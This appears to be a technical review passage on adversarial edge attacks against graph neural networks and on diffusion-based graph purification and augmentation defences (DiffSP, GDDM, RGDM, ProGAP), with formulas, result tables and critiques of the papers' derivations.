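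Suppose an attacker adds 271 links to Cora and the defender applies noise with $\bar\alpha=0.75$. The noise deletes about a quarter of all links, including 68 adversarial ones and 1,355 genuine ones, and adds about 1,355 random links. The noisy graph then has about 4,070 genuine links, 1,355 random ones and 203 adversarial ones. The noise deletes the same share of genuine and adversarial links, so it doesn't separate them. But the adversarial links are now a small part of a larger group of links that don't belong, most of them random, and the model has learned to remove random links. It should also remove the attacker's links to the extent that they look random.

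With $\bar\alpha=0.05$, only about 280 genuine links would remain among some 5,150 random ones. The model would have to generate almost the whole graph from the node features. The result might be a plausible citation graph, but it would not be Cora, and a node's new neighbours might indicate a different class for it.

### Removing the noise

In training, the program picks a random step $t$, adds the corresponding noise to a clean graph, and has a neural network predict the clean graph from the noisy one. For each pair of nodes, this is a classification problem with a cross-entropy loss. DiffSP's network is a graph transformer, which weights each neighbour's contribution by learned attention.

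The purifier does not jump straight to the predicted clean graph. It goes back one step at a time, using

$$p\big(a^{(t-1)}\mid a^{(t)}\big)=\sum_{a\in\{0,1\}} q\big(a^{(t-1)}\mid a^{(t)},a\big)\,\hat p(a),$$

where $a$ is the pair's clean state, $a^{(t)}$ is its current noisy state and $\hat p$ is the network's prediction. Bayes' rule gives $q$ exactly, because the noise probabilities are known. The purifier draws a state for each pair from this distribution, then runs the network again on the new graph.

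For example, suppose $\bar\alpha$ is 0.75 at the current step and 0.93 at the step before, and the network estimates that a current link has only a 10% chance of being genuine. If the link is genuine, it was almost certainly there one step earlier, and if it is noise, there is a 23% chance that it was. The purifier therefore keeps the link with probability $0.1+0.9\times0.23\approx 30\%$. If the link survives, the network scores it again on a slightly cleaner graph, so a suspect link has to survive several draws.

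### More noise for suspect edges

Uniform noise destroys as large a share of genuine links as of adversarial ones. Luo and colleagues therefore give more noise to edges whose endpoints look unusual, which they measure by local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). If $F(r)$ is the share of points within distance $r$ of a given point, its LID at that distance is

$$\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{\ln\big(F((1+\epsilon)r)/F(r)\big)}{\ln(1+\epsilon)}.$$

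The LID measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. For points spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours, and the LID is 1. For points spread evenly over a plane, doubling the radius quadruples the number, and the LID is 2.

DiffSP estimates the LID of node $i$ from the distances $r_1\le\dots\le r_k$ to its $k$ nearest nodes, with $k$ between 4 and 8:

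$$\Gamma_i=-\Big(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_j}{r_k}\Big)^{-1}.$$

It measures distance between the nodes' representations in the classifier's last hidden layer. If a node's four nearest neighbours are at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, its estimate is about 1.7. If they are at 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, the estimate is about 10.5. The second pattern is typical of a node that lies away from every cluster, so that its nearest neighbours are all about equally far away. An attack that moves a node out of its own class might well leave it in such a place.

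The idea comes from work on images. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) presents a classifier that uses LID estimates to recognise adversarial images. It generally did better than several earlier detection measures on five attacks. But in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, an LID detector passed one set of adversarial images as benign 97% of the time, compared with 98% for unmodified images. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021) noted in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* that researchers often used LID as a practical defence without fully explaining why it works.

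On a graph, LID could fail to reveal an attack that succeeds completely. If the attacker's links move a node deep into the cluster of another class, its nearest neighbours are ordinary members of that class and its LID may look ordinary too. LID is also estimated for each node, although the attack changes edges. DiffSP scores the edge between $i$ and $j$ by $\Lambda_{ij}=\Gamma_i\Gamma_j$, so every genuine link of a suspicious node also gets a high score.

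Missing an edge does less harm in DiffSP than in a detector, however, because the score only sets how much noise the edge receives, and the network still evaluates the edge afterwards. Luo and colleagues call their method "prior-free" because it assumes neither homophily nor a low-rank graph, but it does assume that attacked nodes have a high LID, which is a prior about attacks.

### A separate diffusion time for each edge

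Training a network to reverse different amounts of noise on different edges would require attacked graphs, which the defender does not have. Luo and colleagues instead train the network on uniform noise and vary how long each edge stays in the diffusion process.

They multiply the noise part of the matrix by the edge's score, which gives $\bar\alpha^{(t)}I+\Lambda_{ij}(1-\bar\alpha^{(t)})\mathbf 1m^{\top}$. Then they look for the time $\hat t$ at which the ordinary process has the same ratio of noise to signal:

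$$\frac{\Lambda_{ij}\,(1-\bar\alpha^{(t)})}{\bar\alpha^{(t)}}=\frac{1-\bar\alpha^{(\hat t)}}{\bar\alpha^{(\hat t)}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \bar\alpha^{(\hat t)}=\frac{\bar\alpha^{(t)}}{\Lambda_{ij}(1-\bar\alpha^{(t)})+\bar\alpha^{(t)}}.$$

If the reference time $t$ is halfway through the schedule, an edge with a score of 1 keeps that time, and an edge with a score of 0.2 gets a time about 27% of the way through.

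The purifier applies these times with a mask. While the current step number is above an edge's own time $\hat t$, the purifier copies that edge's state from a noisy version of the incoming graph. Once the process reaches $\hat t$, it uses the network's output instead. With six steps, the network can change an edge with $\hat t=2$ only in the last two, so it has few chances to delete that edge. It can change an edge with $\hat t=6$ in all six.

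The proof that each edge has exactly one such time contains mistakes. It assumes $\bar\alpha$ is 0 at the start of the schedule and 1 at the end, but the cosine formula gives the opposite. It also requires every score to lie between 0 and 1. LID estimates normally exceed 1 in any space with more than one meaningful dimension, and the paper defines $\Lambda$ as the product of the estimates, without rescaling. In the example above, an edge between two nodes with estimates of 1.7 has a score of 2.9, and an edge between one of them and the outlier scores about 17.8.

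The result still holds once the schedule's direction is corrected. The ratio $(1-\bar\alpha)/\bar\alpha$ then rises steadily from about 0 to infinity, so it takes every positive value exactly once, however large the score.

The scale of the scores still matters, because the mechanism is supposed to spare normal edges. If denoising starts at the reference time, an edge with a score above 1 gets a time later than the start, so the network controls it from the first step. Edges with scores of 2.9 and 17.8 then get the same treatment, and if all the scores exceed 1, the mechanism does nothing. Removing the mechanism lowered accuracy in Luo and colleagues' tests, so their program probably rescales the scores or starts denoising later than the reference time.

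### Pulling the result towards the attacked graph

Each denoising step involves random draws, so a diffusion model can turn one noisy graph into many different plausible ones. This variety is useful for designing molecules, but a purifier has to recover the original graph, because a different one, however realistic, may have a different correct label.

Luo and colleagues therefore guide the process with the attacked graph. They reason that an attack changes only a few links, so the attacked graph is close to the clean one. The quantity they want to maximise is the transfer entropy

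$$I\big(\hat G^{(t-1)};G_{\text{adv}}\mid \hat G^{(t)}\big)=H\big(\hat G^{(t-1)}\mid\hat G^{(t)}\big)-H\big(\hat G^{(t-1)}\mid\hat G^{(t)},G_{\text{adv}}\big).$$

$H$ is entropy (a measure of uncertainty), $\hat G^{(t)}$ is the partly denoised graph at step $t$, and $G_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked graph. The difference measures how much knowing the attacked graph helps predict the next denoised graph. It is large when the denoised graph follows the attacked one.

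To compute the entropy of a graph, DiffSP runs message passing, compares every pair of nodes' representations with a bell-shaped similarity function, and scales the resulting matrix $\hat K$ so that its diagonal sums to 1. With the paper's settings, the entropy is $-\ln\sum_{ij}\hat K_{ij}^2$. If all nodes are alike, it is 0. If the nodes form two equal groups, alike within each group and completely different across groups, it is $\ln 2$, and with four such groups it is $\ln 4$. So the entropy is roughly the logarithm of the number of communities. For the joint entropy of several graphs, DiffSP multiplies their similarity matrices entry by entry, so two nodes count as similar only if they are similar in every graph.

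Here the derivation in the paper's appendix wrongly computes the conditional entropy $H(X\mid Y)$ as the ratio $H(X,Y)/H(Y)$ instead of the difference $H(X,Y)-H(Y)$. Suppose that the next, current and attacked graphs each split the nodes into two equal groups, and that the three splits are independent. The correct formula gives $(\ln4-\ln2)-(\ln8-\ln4)=0$, because the attacked graph carries no information about the next one. The ratios give $\ln4/\ln2-\ln8/\ln4=2-1.5=0.5$, while an exact match between the next graph and the attacked one would score 1. The printed formula therefore still gives higher scores for similarity to the attacked graph, but it also gives a positive score to unrelated structure.

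The signs of the guidance step disagree as well. Luo and colleagues first write it as

$$\hat A^{(t-1)}\leftarrow \hat A^{(t-1)}+\lambda\,\nabla I,$$

which raises $I$ as intended. The version that their algorithm uses is

$$\hat A^{(t-1)}\leftarrow \hat A^{(t-1)}-\frac{\lambda}{1-\bar\alpha}\,\nabla I,$$

which lowers $I$ and pushes the result away from the attacked graph. The minus sign may be a slip, or the program may compute the gradient of $-I$.

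The new factor $1/(1-\bar\alpha)$ has a similar problem. Luo and colleagues introduced it to weaken the guidance as the graph becomes cleaner, when constant guidance might bring the attack back. But $\bar\alpha$ rises towards 1 as denoising proceeds, so the factor grows from about 1 at the noisiest step to 2 at the halfway point and 15 when $\bar\alpha$ reaches 0.933. The factor would shrink as intended with the reversed schedule from the proof, so the same confusion may have caused both errors.

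Even with every sign corrected, the guidance works against the purifier's main purpose. The attacked graph contains the adversarial edges, and the guidance cannot distinguish them from the rest, so when it preserves the graph's meaning, it also makes the attacker's changes more likely to return.

This tension appeared when Luo and colleagues varied the guidance scale $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100,000 on Cora and on IMDB-BINARY, a set of small graphs of people connected with films. Large values lowered accuracy, which they attribute to adversarial information returning to the graph. Small values barely affected accuracy but made it vary more from run to run. Either sign in the program could cause the drop at large values, because pushing the result strongly away from a mostly correct graph would also lower accuracy.

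In a separate ablation, Luo and colleagues removed one component at a time, and the full system always did better than the version without guidance. In the other test, however, guidance at one ten-thousandth of the setting for Cora made little difference to accuracy. The two results are consistent only if guidance adds little accuracy and mainly makes the output steadier.

### Results on single large graphs

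For node classification, Luo and colleagues trained the classifier on the clean graph, then attacked the graph and compared DiffSP with eleven defences and a plain GCN. The table gives accuracy in per cent. GR-BCD is a greedy variant of PRBCD. MinMax alternates between changing the graph and retraining the model under attack, and DICE deletes links within classes and adds links between them.

| Attack | Budget | Cora, GCN | Cora, DiffSP | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, DiffSP |
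|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBCD | 10% of edges | 55.6 | 75.1 | 45.1 | 64.4 |
| GR-BCD | 10% of edges | 66.3 | 76.8 | 50.6 | 65.6 |
| Nettack | 5 edges per target | 49.3 | 77.8 | 60.8 | 78.8 |
| MinMax | 10% of edges | 59.9 | 75.0 | 52.1 | 61.6 |
| DICE | 20% of edges | 69.6 | 76.0 | 57.5 | 65.4 |
| Random links | 30% of edges | 70.4 | 77.6 | 56.2 | 66.8 |

DiffSP had the best average on every graph, but its lead over the strongest baseline was sometimes negligible. On Cora, an adversarially trained GNN reached 75.8% under DICE, and Soft-Median reached 77.5% under random links. Some baseline figures also look unreliable. ElasticGCN has the same mean and standard deviation under MinMax on Cora and Citeseer, $17.05\pm5.33$, and RGCN has identical figures on two other graphs. These are probably copying errors.

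DiffSP did worse than an undefended GCN in two cases, both on Photo, a graph of about 7,500 products linked when people buy them together. DiffSP's accuracy was 83.5% under DICE, compared with 84.6% for the GCN, and 84.6% under random links, compared with 85.4%. Luo and colleagues suggest that weak attacks add many plausible-looking links, which mislead the model. This is a strange explanation for the second case, since the network is trained to remove random links. A simpler possibility is that weak attacks leave little to repair, so the damage that purification does to genuine links shows up in the accuracy. Accuracy on unattacked graphs would show whether this is right, but the paper does not report it.

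The node-classification tests are also transductive. The diffusion model trained on pieces of the same graph that it later had to restore, with the same node features, so it may have memorised the clean graph. DiffSP's accuracy on Cora stays between 75.0% and 77.8% under six very different attacks. Such stable accuracy would be expected if the purifier removes every attack, but also if it mostly reproduces a memorised graph.

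### Results on many small graphs

Memorisation is less of a worry in graph classification, because the test graphs are new to the model. Luo and colleagues used five collections of small graphs, kept 10% of each for testing, and let the attacker change 20% of each graph's edges. The table shows percentage accuracy on IMDB-BINARY, where the task is telling action films from romances. GradArgmax picks changes greedily by gradient, and CAMA concentrates them on the part of the graph that matters most to the classifier. The last column gives results for a diffusion model trained on a different collection, IMDB-MULTI, which covers three genres.

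| Attack | GCN | DiffSP | DiffSP, trained on IMDB-MULTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBCD | 50.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| GradArgmax | 62.8 | 76.0 | 75.0 |
| CAMA | 52.2 | 75.9 | 75.1 |

On IMDB-BINARY, PRBCD reduced the GCN to guessing between two classes, and DiffSP recovered 23 points of accuracy. Training the purifier on IMDB-MULTI instead lowered accuracy by at most one point. When it was trained on IMDB-BINARY and used on IMDB-MULTI, the loss was at most 1.7 points. The purifier must have learned something more general than particular graphs, but the two collections are closely related, so the test gives little evidence of how well it would transfer from film networks to, say, molecules.

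The gains elsewhere were less impressive. On COLLAB, a set of research collaboration networks, DiffSP averaged 67.6%, while IDGL, a method that learns a graph's structure together with the classifier, averaged 67.3%. MUTAG has only 188 molecules, so its test set has about 19, and each one changes accuracy by about five points. Few defences exist for graph classification, so most of the methods compared with DiffSP were general ones for that task. None was a purifier from the earlier sections.

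Accuracy rose with the first few purification steps and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues tried up to nine steps on IMDB-BINARY and twelve on Cora, and accuracy did not decline significantly, although too much noise should in theory erase the graph. They attribute this to the LID mechanism sparing normal edges, but on Cora memorisation could produce the same pattern.

### The cost of considering every pair

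DiffSP predicts a state for every pair of nodes, which lets it restore deleted links but makes its running time grow with the square of the number of nodes. Photo, the largest graph in the experiments, has about 28 million pairs. OGB-arXiv has about 14 billion, and the purifier would have to consider each of them at each of about six steps. The guidance also needs a similarity value for every pair, so on OGB-arXiv it runs into the same memory limit as PGD.

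GOOD-AT and GPR-GAE avoid this at test time by scoring only existing links. The ability to restore links therefore takes a lot of computation, and Luo and colleagues did not measure how much it contributes to DiffSP's accuracy. Their aims for future work include reducing the running time and testing attacks on node features. DiffSP passes features through unchanged, so altered features would reach both the network and the classifier.

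### An attacker who knows about the purifier

None of the attacks in these experiments took DiffSP into account. For graph classification, Luo and colleagues computed the attacks on a surrogate GCN with the same architecture as the classifier, so they were close to direct attacks on the undefended GCN but only transfer attacks on DiffSP. The gains of 20 points on Cora and 23 points on IMDB-BINARY were measured against an attacker who assumes the target is a plain GCN.

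An informed attacker could use the denoising network's probabilities for every pair of nodes and search only among pairs with high probabilities, as in the attack on the Jaccard filter. The guidance would then help to preserve those edges. Random draws make gradients noisy, but the attacker could average them over many runs, as in the attacks on randomised image purifiers described later, or use EvA's genetic search instead.

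The later re-test by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RGDM*, did not include such an attack on DiffSP. It placed DiffSP in front of SG-GSR, a GNN that refines the graph during training, and used Metattack with a 25% budget. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Graph | SG-GSR alone | SG-GSR with DiffSP |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.8 | 76.8 |
| Citeseer | 72.7 | 71.8 |
| Polblogs | 87.8 | 85.6 |
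| Pubmed | 87.2 | 86.8 |

Adding DiffSP lowered accuracy on all four graphs, although only the drop on Polblogs clearly exceeds the variation between runs. The test puts DiffSP at a disadvantage, because Metattack is a poisoning attack and Luo and colleagues designed DiffSP to learn from clean graphs. SG-GSR was also already robust, so DiffSP had little room to improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues ran an adaptive attack only against SG-GSR and their own method, so DiffSP still appears to lack a published test against an attacker who knows how it works.

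## GDDM and RGDM: diffusion models when the training graph is already attacked

DiffSP learns what a graph should look like from an unattacked copy. Under poisoning, the defender may have only a graph that already contains the attacker's links, and a generative model that fits this graph well may reproduce them.

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) makes this argument about generative models in general. Its attack changes how often two features occur together in the training data but not how often each one occurs, so checking one feature at a time would not reveal the attack. A generator that captures the training data accurately then reproduces the false association in the data it generates.

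With a 25% budget on Cora, Metattack changes about 1,270 links. If it only added links, one in five links in the attacked graph would be fake. *EDoG* handles small attacks by training on small subgraphs, most of which are clean. At that rate of fake links, only about one random 40-link subgraph in 7,500 would be clean.

*Transferring Robustness for Graph Neural Network Against Poisoning Attacks* (2019) uses clean graphs from a similar field, because adversarial edges are hard to identify within a poisoned graph. The method attacks the clean graphs with Metattack, so that the adversarial edges are known, and trains a GNN to penalise those edges. It then transfers that ability to the poisoned graph. GDDM also relies on clean data, while RGDM trains on the attacked graph and limits what the generator can learn from it.

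### GDDM: regrowing the attacked graph from its own links

*Graph Defense Diffusion Model* introduced GDDM in January 2025. DiffSP's noise both adds and deletes links, but GDDM's noise only deletes them, so the fully noisy graph is empty. A neural network learns to reverse this by adding links step by step. To save computation, each step first picks the nodes that should gain a link, then considers only pairs of those nodes. It picks node $i$ with probability

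$$1-\Big(1-\frac{\beta_t\,\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\Big)^{d_i^0-d_i^t}.$$

Here $d_i^0$ is the node's degree in the finished graph, $d_i^t$ is its degree at the current step, $\beta_t$ is the share of links that the noise deletes at step $t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share that survives the first $t$ steps. The fraction is the chance that a given missing link returns at this step. If that chance is 0.1 and a node has two of its eight links so far, the step picks the node with probability $1-0.9^6\approx 47\%$. At test time $d_i^0$ comes from the attacked graph, so if an attacker has raised a target's degree from three to eight, GDDM tries to give it eight links.

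The network takes as input the nodes' degrees, the links generated so far, the step number and a summary of the whole graph, but not node features.

Left to itself, this process would generate a plausible graph that joins the wrong papers. GDDM's structure-driven refiner therefore compares each new version with the attacked graph $A'$ and deletes every link that $A'$ does not contain:

$$A^t \leftarrow A' \odot A^t,$$

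where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. Generation stops when the graph reaches a chosen size, between 70% and 95% in the experiments. If the steps run out first, the process goes back to the halfway point and continues from the current graph.

With the refiner, GDDM only chooses which links to keep from the graph it receives, so it cannot restore a link that the attacker deleted. The method depends on the refiner. Without it, accuracy on Cora was 32.5%, little better than assigning every paper to the largest class, which holds about 30% of them. The GDDM paper lists the same accuracy for every attack budget from 5% to 25%, so the figure probably comes from one experiment.

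Next, the feature-constrained regulariser tries to remove leftover adversarial links. It ranks links by the squared difference between their endpoints' features, $\|X_i-X_j\|^2$, and deletes the highest-ranked ones if at least one endpoint has few links. This is a fixed similarity filter, and in one respect it is cruder than Jaccard's. When the features record which words a paper contains, the squared difference counts the words that appear in only one of the two papers. Two papers with 30 words each, 15 of them shared, differ by 30, while two papers with 10 words each and none in common differ by only 20, so the regulariser would delete the first link before the second.

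The degree condition comes from plots of attacked graphs, in which adversarial links usually had at least one endpoint with few links. But the plots draw adversarial links on top of clean ones, so they cannot show how many clean links also have such an endpoint. Many must, because most nodes in citation graphs have few links.

### Local attacks and the list of targets

Against a global attack, GDDM starts from an empty graph and rebuilds all the links. Against a local attack, it deletes and rebuilds only the links that touch the target nodes. This requires the defender to know that the attack is local and which nodes it targets.

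The main test used Nettack on nodes with more than ten links. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with zero or five changes per target. STABLE learns a refined graph structure without labels, and Guard deletes links between a target and likely attacker nodes. The second-last column shows GDDM when it rebuilds the whole graph, as it would if the defender did not know the targets.

| Graph | Changes | GCN | SVD-GCN | STABLE | Guard | GDDM, targets unknown | GDDM, targets known |
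|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0 | 81.5 | 77.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 82.0 |
| Cora | 5 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.7 | 61.9 | 62.1 | 78.7 |
| Citeseer | 0 | 83.1 | 78.0 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Citeseer | 5 | 43.3 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 79.1 | 81.5 |
| Chameleon | 0 | 59.2 | 50.6 | 51.1 | 59.0 | 57.9 | 58.0 |
| Chameleon | 5 | 40.6 | 45.7 | 46.5 | 45.9 | 53.9 | 54.8 |

GDDM lost very little accuracy when the target nodes were known. On Cora, its accuracy was more than 16 points lower when they were unknown, which put it below both STABLE and SVD-GCN. On Citeseer and Chameleon, it kept a clear lead whether or not the targets were known. A defender could use a detector such as Zhang and colleagues' to identify likely targets, but the detector would miss some and flag many clean nodes.

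The global-attack test used GraD, a variant of Metattack that concentrates on nodes the classifier is moderately sure about. As the attack budget rose from 5% to 25%, accuracy with GDDM fell from 78.7% to 69.8% on Cora and from 69.6% to 61.5% on Citeseer. At the 25% budget, the regulariser added 3.0 points on Cora and 0.8 on Citeseer. GDDM outperformed the other defences in most but not all cases.

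### The clean graph that GDDM needs

These are poisoning tests, so the classifier has to train on GDDM's output. But GDDM's own network trains on the clean graph. On Cora, the defender must therefore already have a clean copy of the graph being repaired, and it would be simpler to train the classifier on that copy. GDDM would still make sense if the clean copy were an old snapshot and the graph had since grown, but the tests do not cover this case.

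The version of the paper published in 2026 offers a better solution, which is to train the network on a different graph from the one being defended. The two graphs can have different vocabularies because the network uses degrees rather than features. Accuracy on Pubmed was 86.9% with a network trained on Cora, but only 69.7% with one trained on QM9, a collection of small molecules whose degree distribution is unlike Pubmed's. The defender therefore needs a clean graph with similar degrees, which is easier to find than a clean copy of the attacked one.

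No attacker in these tests knew about GDDM. An attacker who did could add links between well-connected nodes, because the regulariser only deletes links with at least one poorly connected endpoint. The strongest attacks on SVD-GCN used a similar strategy.

Wang and colleagues later placed GDDM in front of SG-GSR, the robust GNN they also combined with DiffSP, and attacked with Metattack at 25%. GDDM lowered accuracy on all four graphs, by 0.6 points on Cora, 1.1 on Citeseer, 3.0 on Polblogs and 1.3 on Pubmed. As with DiffSP, purification could add little because SG-GSR already extracts a cleaner subgraph while it trains.

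### RGDM: generating new nodes from an attacked graph

RGDM, which Wang and colleagues published in November 2026, needs no clean graph. It keeps every link of the attacked graph and adds synthetic nodes, each with features, a class label and links to existing nodes. The classifier then trains on the enlarged graph.

The first part of RGDM is an autoencoder that encodes each node as a vector and decodes the vectors into features and links. Before the encoder combines a node with its neighbours, a learned mask $S$ rejects some links based on the features of their two endpoints. To save time, the decoder sorts the nodes into clusters, predicts which clusters contain a given node's neighbours, and searches only those clusters. On Pubmed, with 100 clusters of 198 nodes, this cuts the number of scores computed per node from 19,800 to about 546 on average.

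The training loss is

$$\|X-\hat X\|^2+\|C-\hat C\|^2+\|M-\hat M\|^2+\tau_S\Big(\|C\circ S_C-\hat C\|^2+\|M\circ S_M-\hat M\|_1\Big)+\tau_T\sum_{i>r_0}\lambda_i .$$

$X$ holds the features, $C$ records which clusters each node links to, $M$ records the links inside clusters, and hats mark the decoder's output. $S_C$ and $S_M$ are the mask in the same two-stage form. The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues, in descending order, of the matrix of similarities between the nodes' vectors.

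The first three terms reward the autoencoder for reproducing the attacked graph, including its fake links, while the terms with $\tau_S$ reward it for reproducing only the links that pass the mask. These goals conflict wherever the mask rejects a link. Suppose the mask rejects all of a node's links to some cluster, and the decoder gives that cluster the score $x$. The relevant part of the loss is $(1-x)^2+\tau_S x^2$, which is lowest at $x=1/(1+\tau_S)$. The decoder searches a cluster only if its score is above one half, so $\tau_S$ must be greater than 1 to bring the score below that threshold.

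The last term pushes the vectors towards a few shared patterns, which applies the idea behind SVD-GCN to the nodes' vectors instead of the adjacency matrix. Wang and colleagues found that the strongest fifth of the patterns held 84% of the information about class labels on Cora, 81% on Citeseer and 78% on Pubmed, and that the attack's effect was more spread out. They also proved an error bound for a simple linear classifier on these vectors, but they say it guarantees nothing about the GNN that trains on the final graph.

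The second part is a diffusion model that works on the vectors of the labelled nodes. It adds Gaussian noise to them and learns to remove the noise, given each node's class. To make a synthetic node, it starts from pure noise, denoises it for a chosen class, and passes the result to the decoder.

### Does an ordinary generator copy the attack?

RGDM's experiments include the most direct evidence on whether a generator learns the tampering. Pro-GNN reached 69.7% accuracy when trained on Cora after a 25% Metattack. Adding nodes from a plain diffusion model trained on the attacked graph lowered this to 68.2%, while adding RGDM's nodes raised it to 72.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to noise passing from the attacked graph to the synthetic nodes. But the plain model trained on node features, and they describe the attack as changing links. The drop may instead come from how they attached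 the new nodes, linking each to its most similar existing nodes.

DoG, an earlier generator from the same group, is a better comparison because it has a similar autoencoder and diffusion model but no protection against attacks. The table gives accuracy in per cent with SG-GSR under the same attack.

| Training graph | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked graph alone | 77.8 | 72.7 | 87.8 | 87.2 |
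| With DoG's nodes | 75.6 | 71.0 | 85.3 | 85.1 |
| With RGDM's nodes | 79.1 | 75.3 | 88.8 | 88.6 |

The unprotected generator lowered accuracy on every graph. On Cora, adding the mask to DoG raised accuracy to 76.6%, and adding the low-rank term raised it to 77.4%, but accuracy passed that of SG-GSR alone only with the new decoder. Since each protection helped, a good explanation for the harm is that the generator copied the tampering in its training graph.

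The result is quite different with a plain GCN, which reached 47.5% on the attacked Cora graph, 59.4% with DoG's nodes and 61.4% with RGDM's. DoG has no protection, but its nodes still added about 12 points, compared with 14 for RGDM's. Extra labelled data helps a badly damaged classifier even if some of it is contaminated. The GCN with RGDM's nodes was still 16 points behind SG-GSR without them.

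### Repairing the graph compared with adding to it

Wang and colleagues also turned RGDM into a purifier that adds noise to each existing node's vector, denoises it, and decodes the result into new features and links that replace the old ones. They compared the two uses on Cora under Metattack at 25%, with Pro-GNN as the classifier.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Pro-GNN on the attacked graph | 69.7 |
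| Purification only | 71.0 |
| Augmentation only | 72.3 |
| Purification and augmentation | 72.9 |

Augmentation gained 2.6 points, twice as much as purification. Together they gained 3.2, less than the 3.9-point sum of their separate gains, so they partly fix the same damage. The 0.6 points that purification adds to augmentation could be chance, because Pro-GNN's accuracy varied by 1.7 points between runs and the comparison includes no measure of spread. The comparison also covers only one graph, one attack and one classifier.

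The result is surprising if augmentation works by diluting the bad links. In the worked example from the background section, two fake links had pushed the target to −0.132. Deleting one of them brings it back to 0.117. Adding one synthetic class A neighbour with the value 0.5 and no other links brings it only to 0.009, and it takes two such neighbours to reach 0.132. RGDM adds far fewer links than that. On Cora it added 912, which lowered the ratio of adversarial changes to links from 25% to about 21%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 20,000 synthetic links. Wang and colleagues themselves note that lowering the ratio this way removes no adversarial links and does not establish robustness.

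The gain more likely comes from the labels. At this budget RGDM added five synthetic nodes for every labelled one. If 10% of the nodes had labels, as is usual in these tests, that is about 1,240 new labelled nodes, more than the number of new links. Li and colleagues found that Metattack makes nearly all its changes around the training nodes, so new labelled nodes give the classifier examples whose surroundings the attacker has not changed. More labels also help without an attack. On the clean Cora graph, RGDM raised Pro-GNN's accuracy by 1.3 points, half its gain under attack.

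If this is right, augmentation does little for a classifier that is already in use, because its weights are fixed and new labels cannot change them. Only the weak dilution effect remains. Wang and colleagues tested only classifiers trained on the augmented graph. Adding data is an alternative to purification under poisoning, where retraining is necessary anyway, but there is no evidence that it can replace purification against evasion attacks.

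Augmentation avoids purification's usual loss of accuracy on clean graphs. RGDM raised clean accuracy on all four graphs, by 0.4 to 1.7 points for a GCN. But it takes more computation, with training taking about an hour on Cora and five hours on Pubmed. On OGB-arXiv, where the autoencoder alone took seven and a half hours, RGDM raised a GCN's accuracy from 55.0% to 56.2% under a 20% attack.

### An attacker who knows about RGDM

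Unlike GDDM, RGDM was tested against an informed attacker, who knows the generator, the mask, the low-rank term and the classifier, and runs Metattack on the finished augmented graph. The attacker has the same budget of changes as before and may also alter the links of the synthetic nodes. A second version of the attack computes gradients through the mask by replacing its yes-or-no decisions with a smooth substitute. The table gives SG-GSR's accuracy in per cent without and with RGDM's nodes.

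| Attack | Synthetic nodes | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the finished graph | none | 74.8 | 69.5 | 84.7 | 84.9 |
| On the finished graph | RGDM's | 77.8 | 73.4 | 87.6 | 87.2 |
| Through the mask | none | 74.5 | 69.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Through the mask | RGDM's | 76.9 | 72.4 | 86.6 | 86.3 |

RGDM kept a lead of 1.7 to 3.9 points. The attack through the mask was stronger and reduced the lead on every graph, so knowing more about the defence helped the attacker. Neither attack uses gradients through the diffusion model's random sampling, and Wang and colleagues say the results do not show that the defence is immune to arbitrary adaptive attacks.

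The attack's timing is a larger gap in the test, because the attacker changes the graph only after the generator has finished. So the test does not cover changes meant to corrupt what the generator learns, such as a few links that make it attach its class A nodes to class B neighbours. In practice an attacker would have to target the generator's training, because poisoning happens before the defence runs and the synthetic nodes are on the defender's own computer. The small differences between the two attacks are therefore little evidence of how well RGDM would resist an attack designed for its training.

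## Purifiers that reuse pre-trained models: graph prompts and language-model embeddings

Most of the learned defences described so far must be trained from scratch for every new graph. GOOD-AT, for example, needs new simulated attacks and new detectors, and RGDM needs hours of training on a graph the size of Pubmed. A single small graph also contains few examples of the weak spots that attackers exploit, so a purifier trained on it alone may learn a poor rule.

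Two papers from 2026 try to avoid this burden by reusing a pre-trained model. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* introduces ProGAP, which trains an edge detector once and adapts it to each new graph with two short learned vectors. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) uses language models to compare the texts of linked nodes.

### Steering a frozen detector with prompts

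In graph prompt learning, a developer trains a GNN on a graph with plenty of data and then freezes its weights. On a new graph, the user learns only a small vector, called a prompt, and adds it to the node features so that they suit the frozen network. The simplest method, GPF, adds the same vector to every node's features.

ProGAP's frozen network is an edge detector. The defender attacks a clean source graph with PGD, labels the original edges 1 and the added ones 0, and trains the detector to predict the label from

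$$d_{uv}=\alpha\,t_{uv}+(1-\alpha)\,s_{uv}.$$

A small network computes $t_{uv}$ from the same input as GOOD-AT's detectors, namely a GCN's output for both endpoints and their raw features. $s_{uv}$ is the cosine similarity of the endpoints' features, and $\alpha$ is a learned weight. A low $d_{uv}$ marks a suspect edge.

On the new graph, ProGAP looks for nodes that attackers are likely to exploit. It measures the average feature similarity $H$ of linked nodes, and counts a node as low-degree if it has fewer links than

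$$\tau=\mu-H\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the degrees. If nodes average 4 links with a standard deviation of 5 and $H=0.2$, the threshold is 3, so nodes with one or two links count. If $H=0.8$, the threshold is 0 and no node does. The same formula, applied to each node's average similarity to its neighbours, picks out low-similarity nodes. ProGAP then finds the nodes whose links go mostly to low-degree nodes and adds one prompt to their features, and does the same with a second prompt for links to low-similarity nodes.

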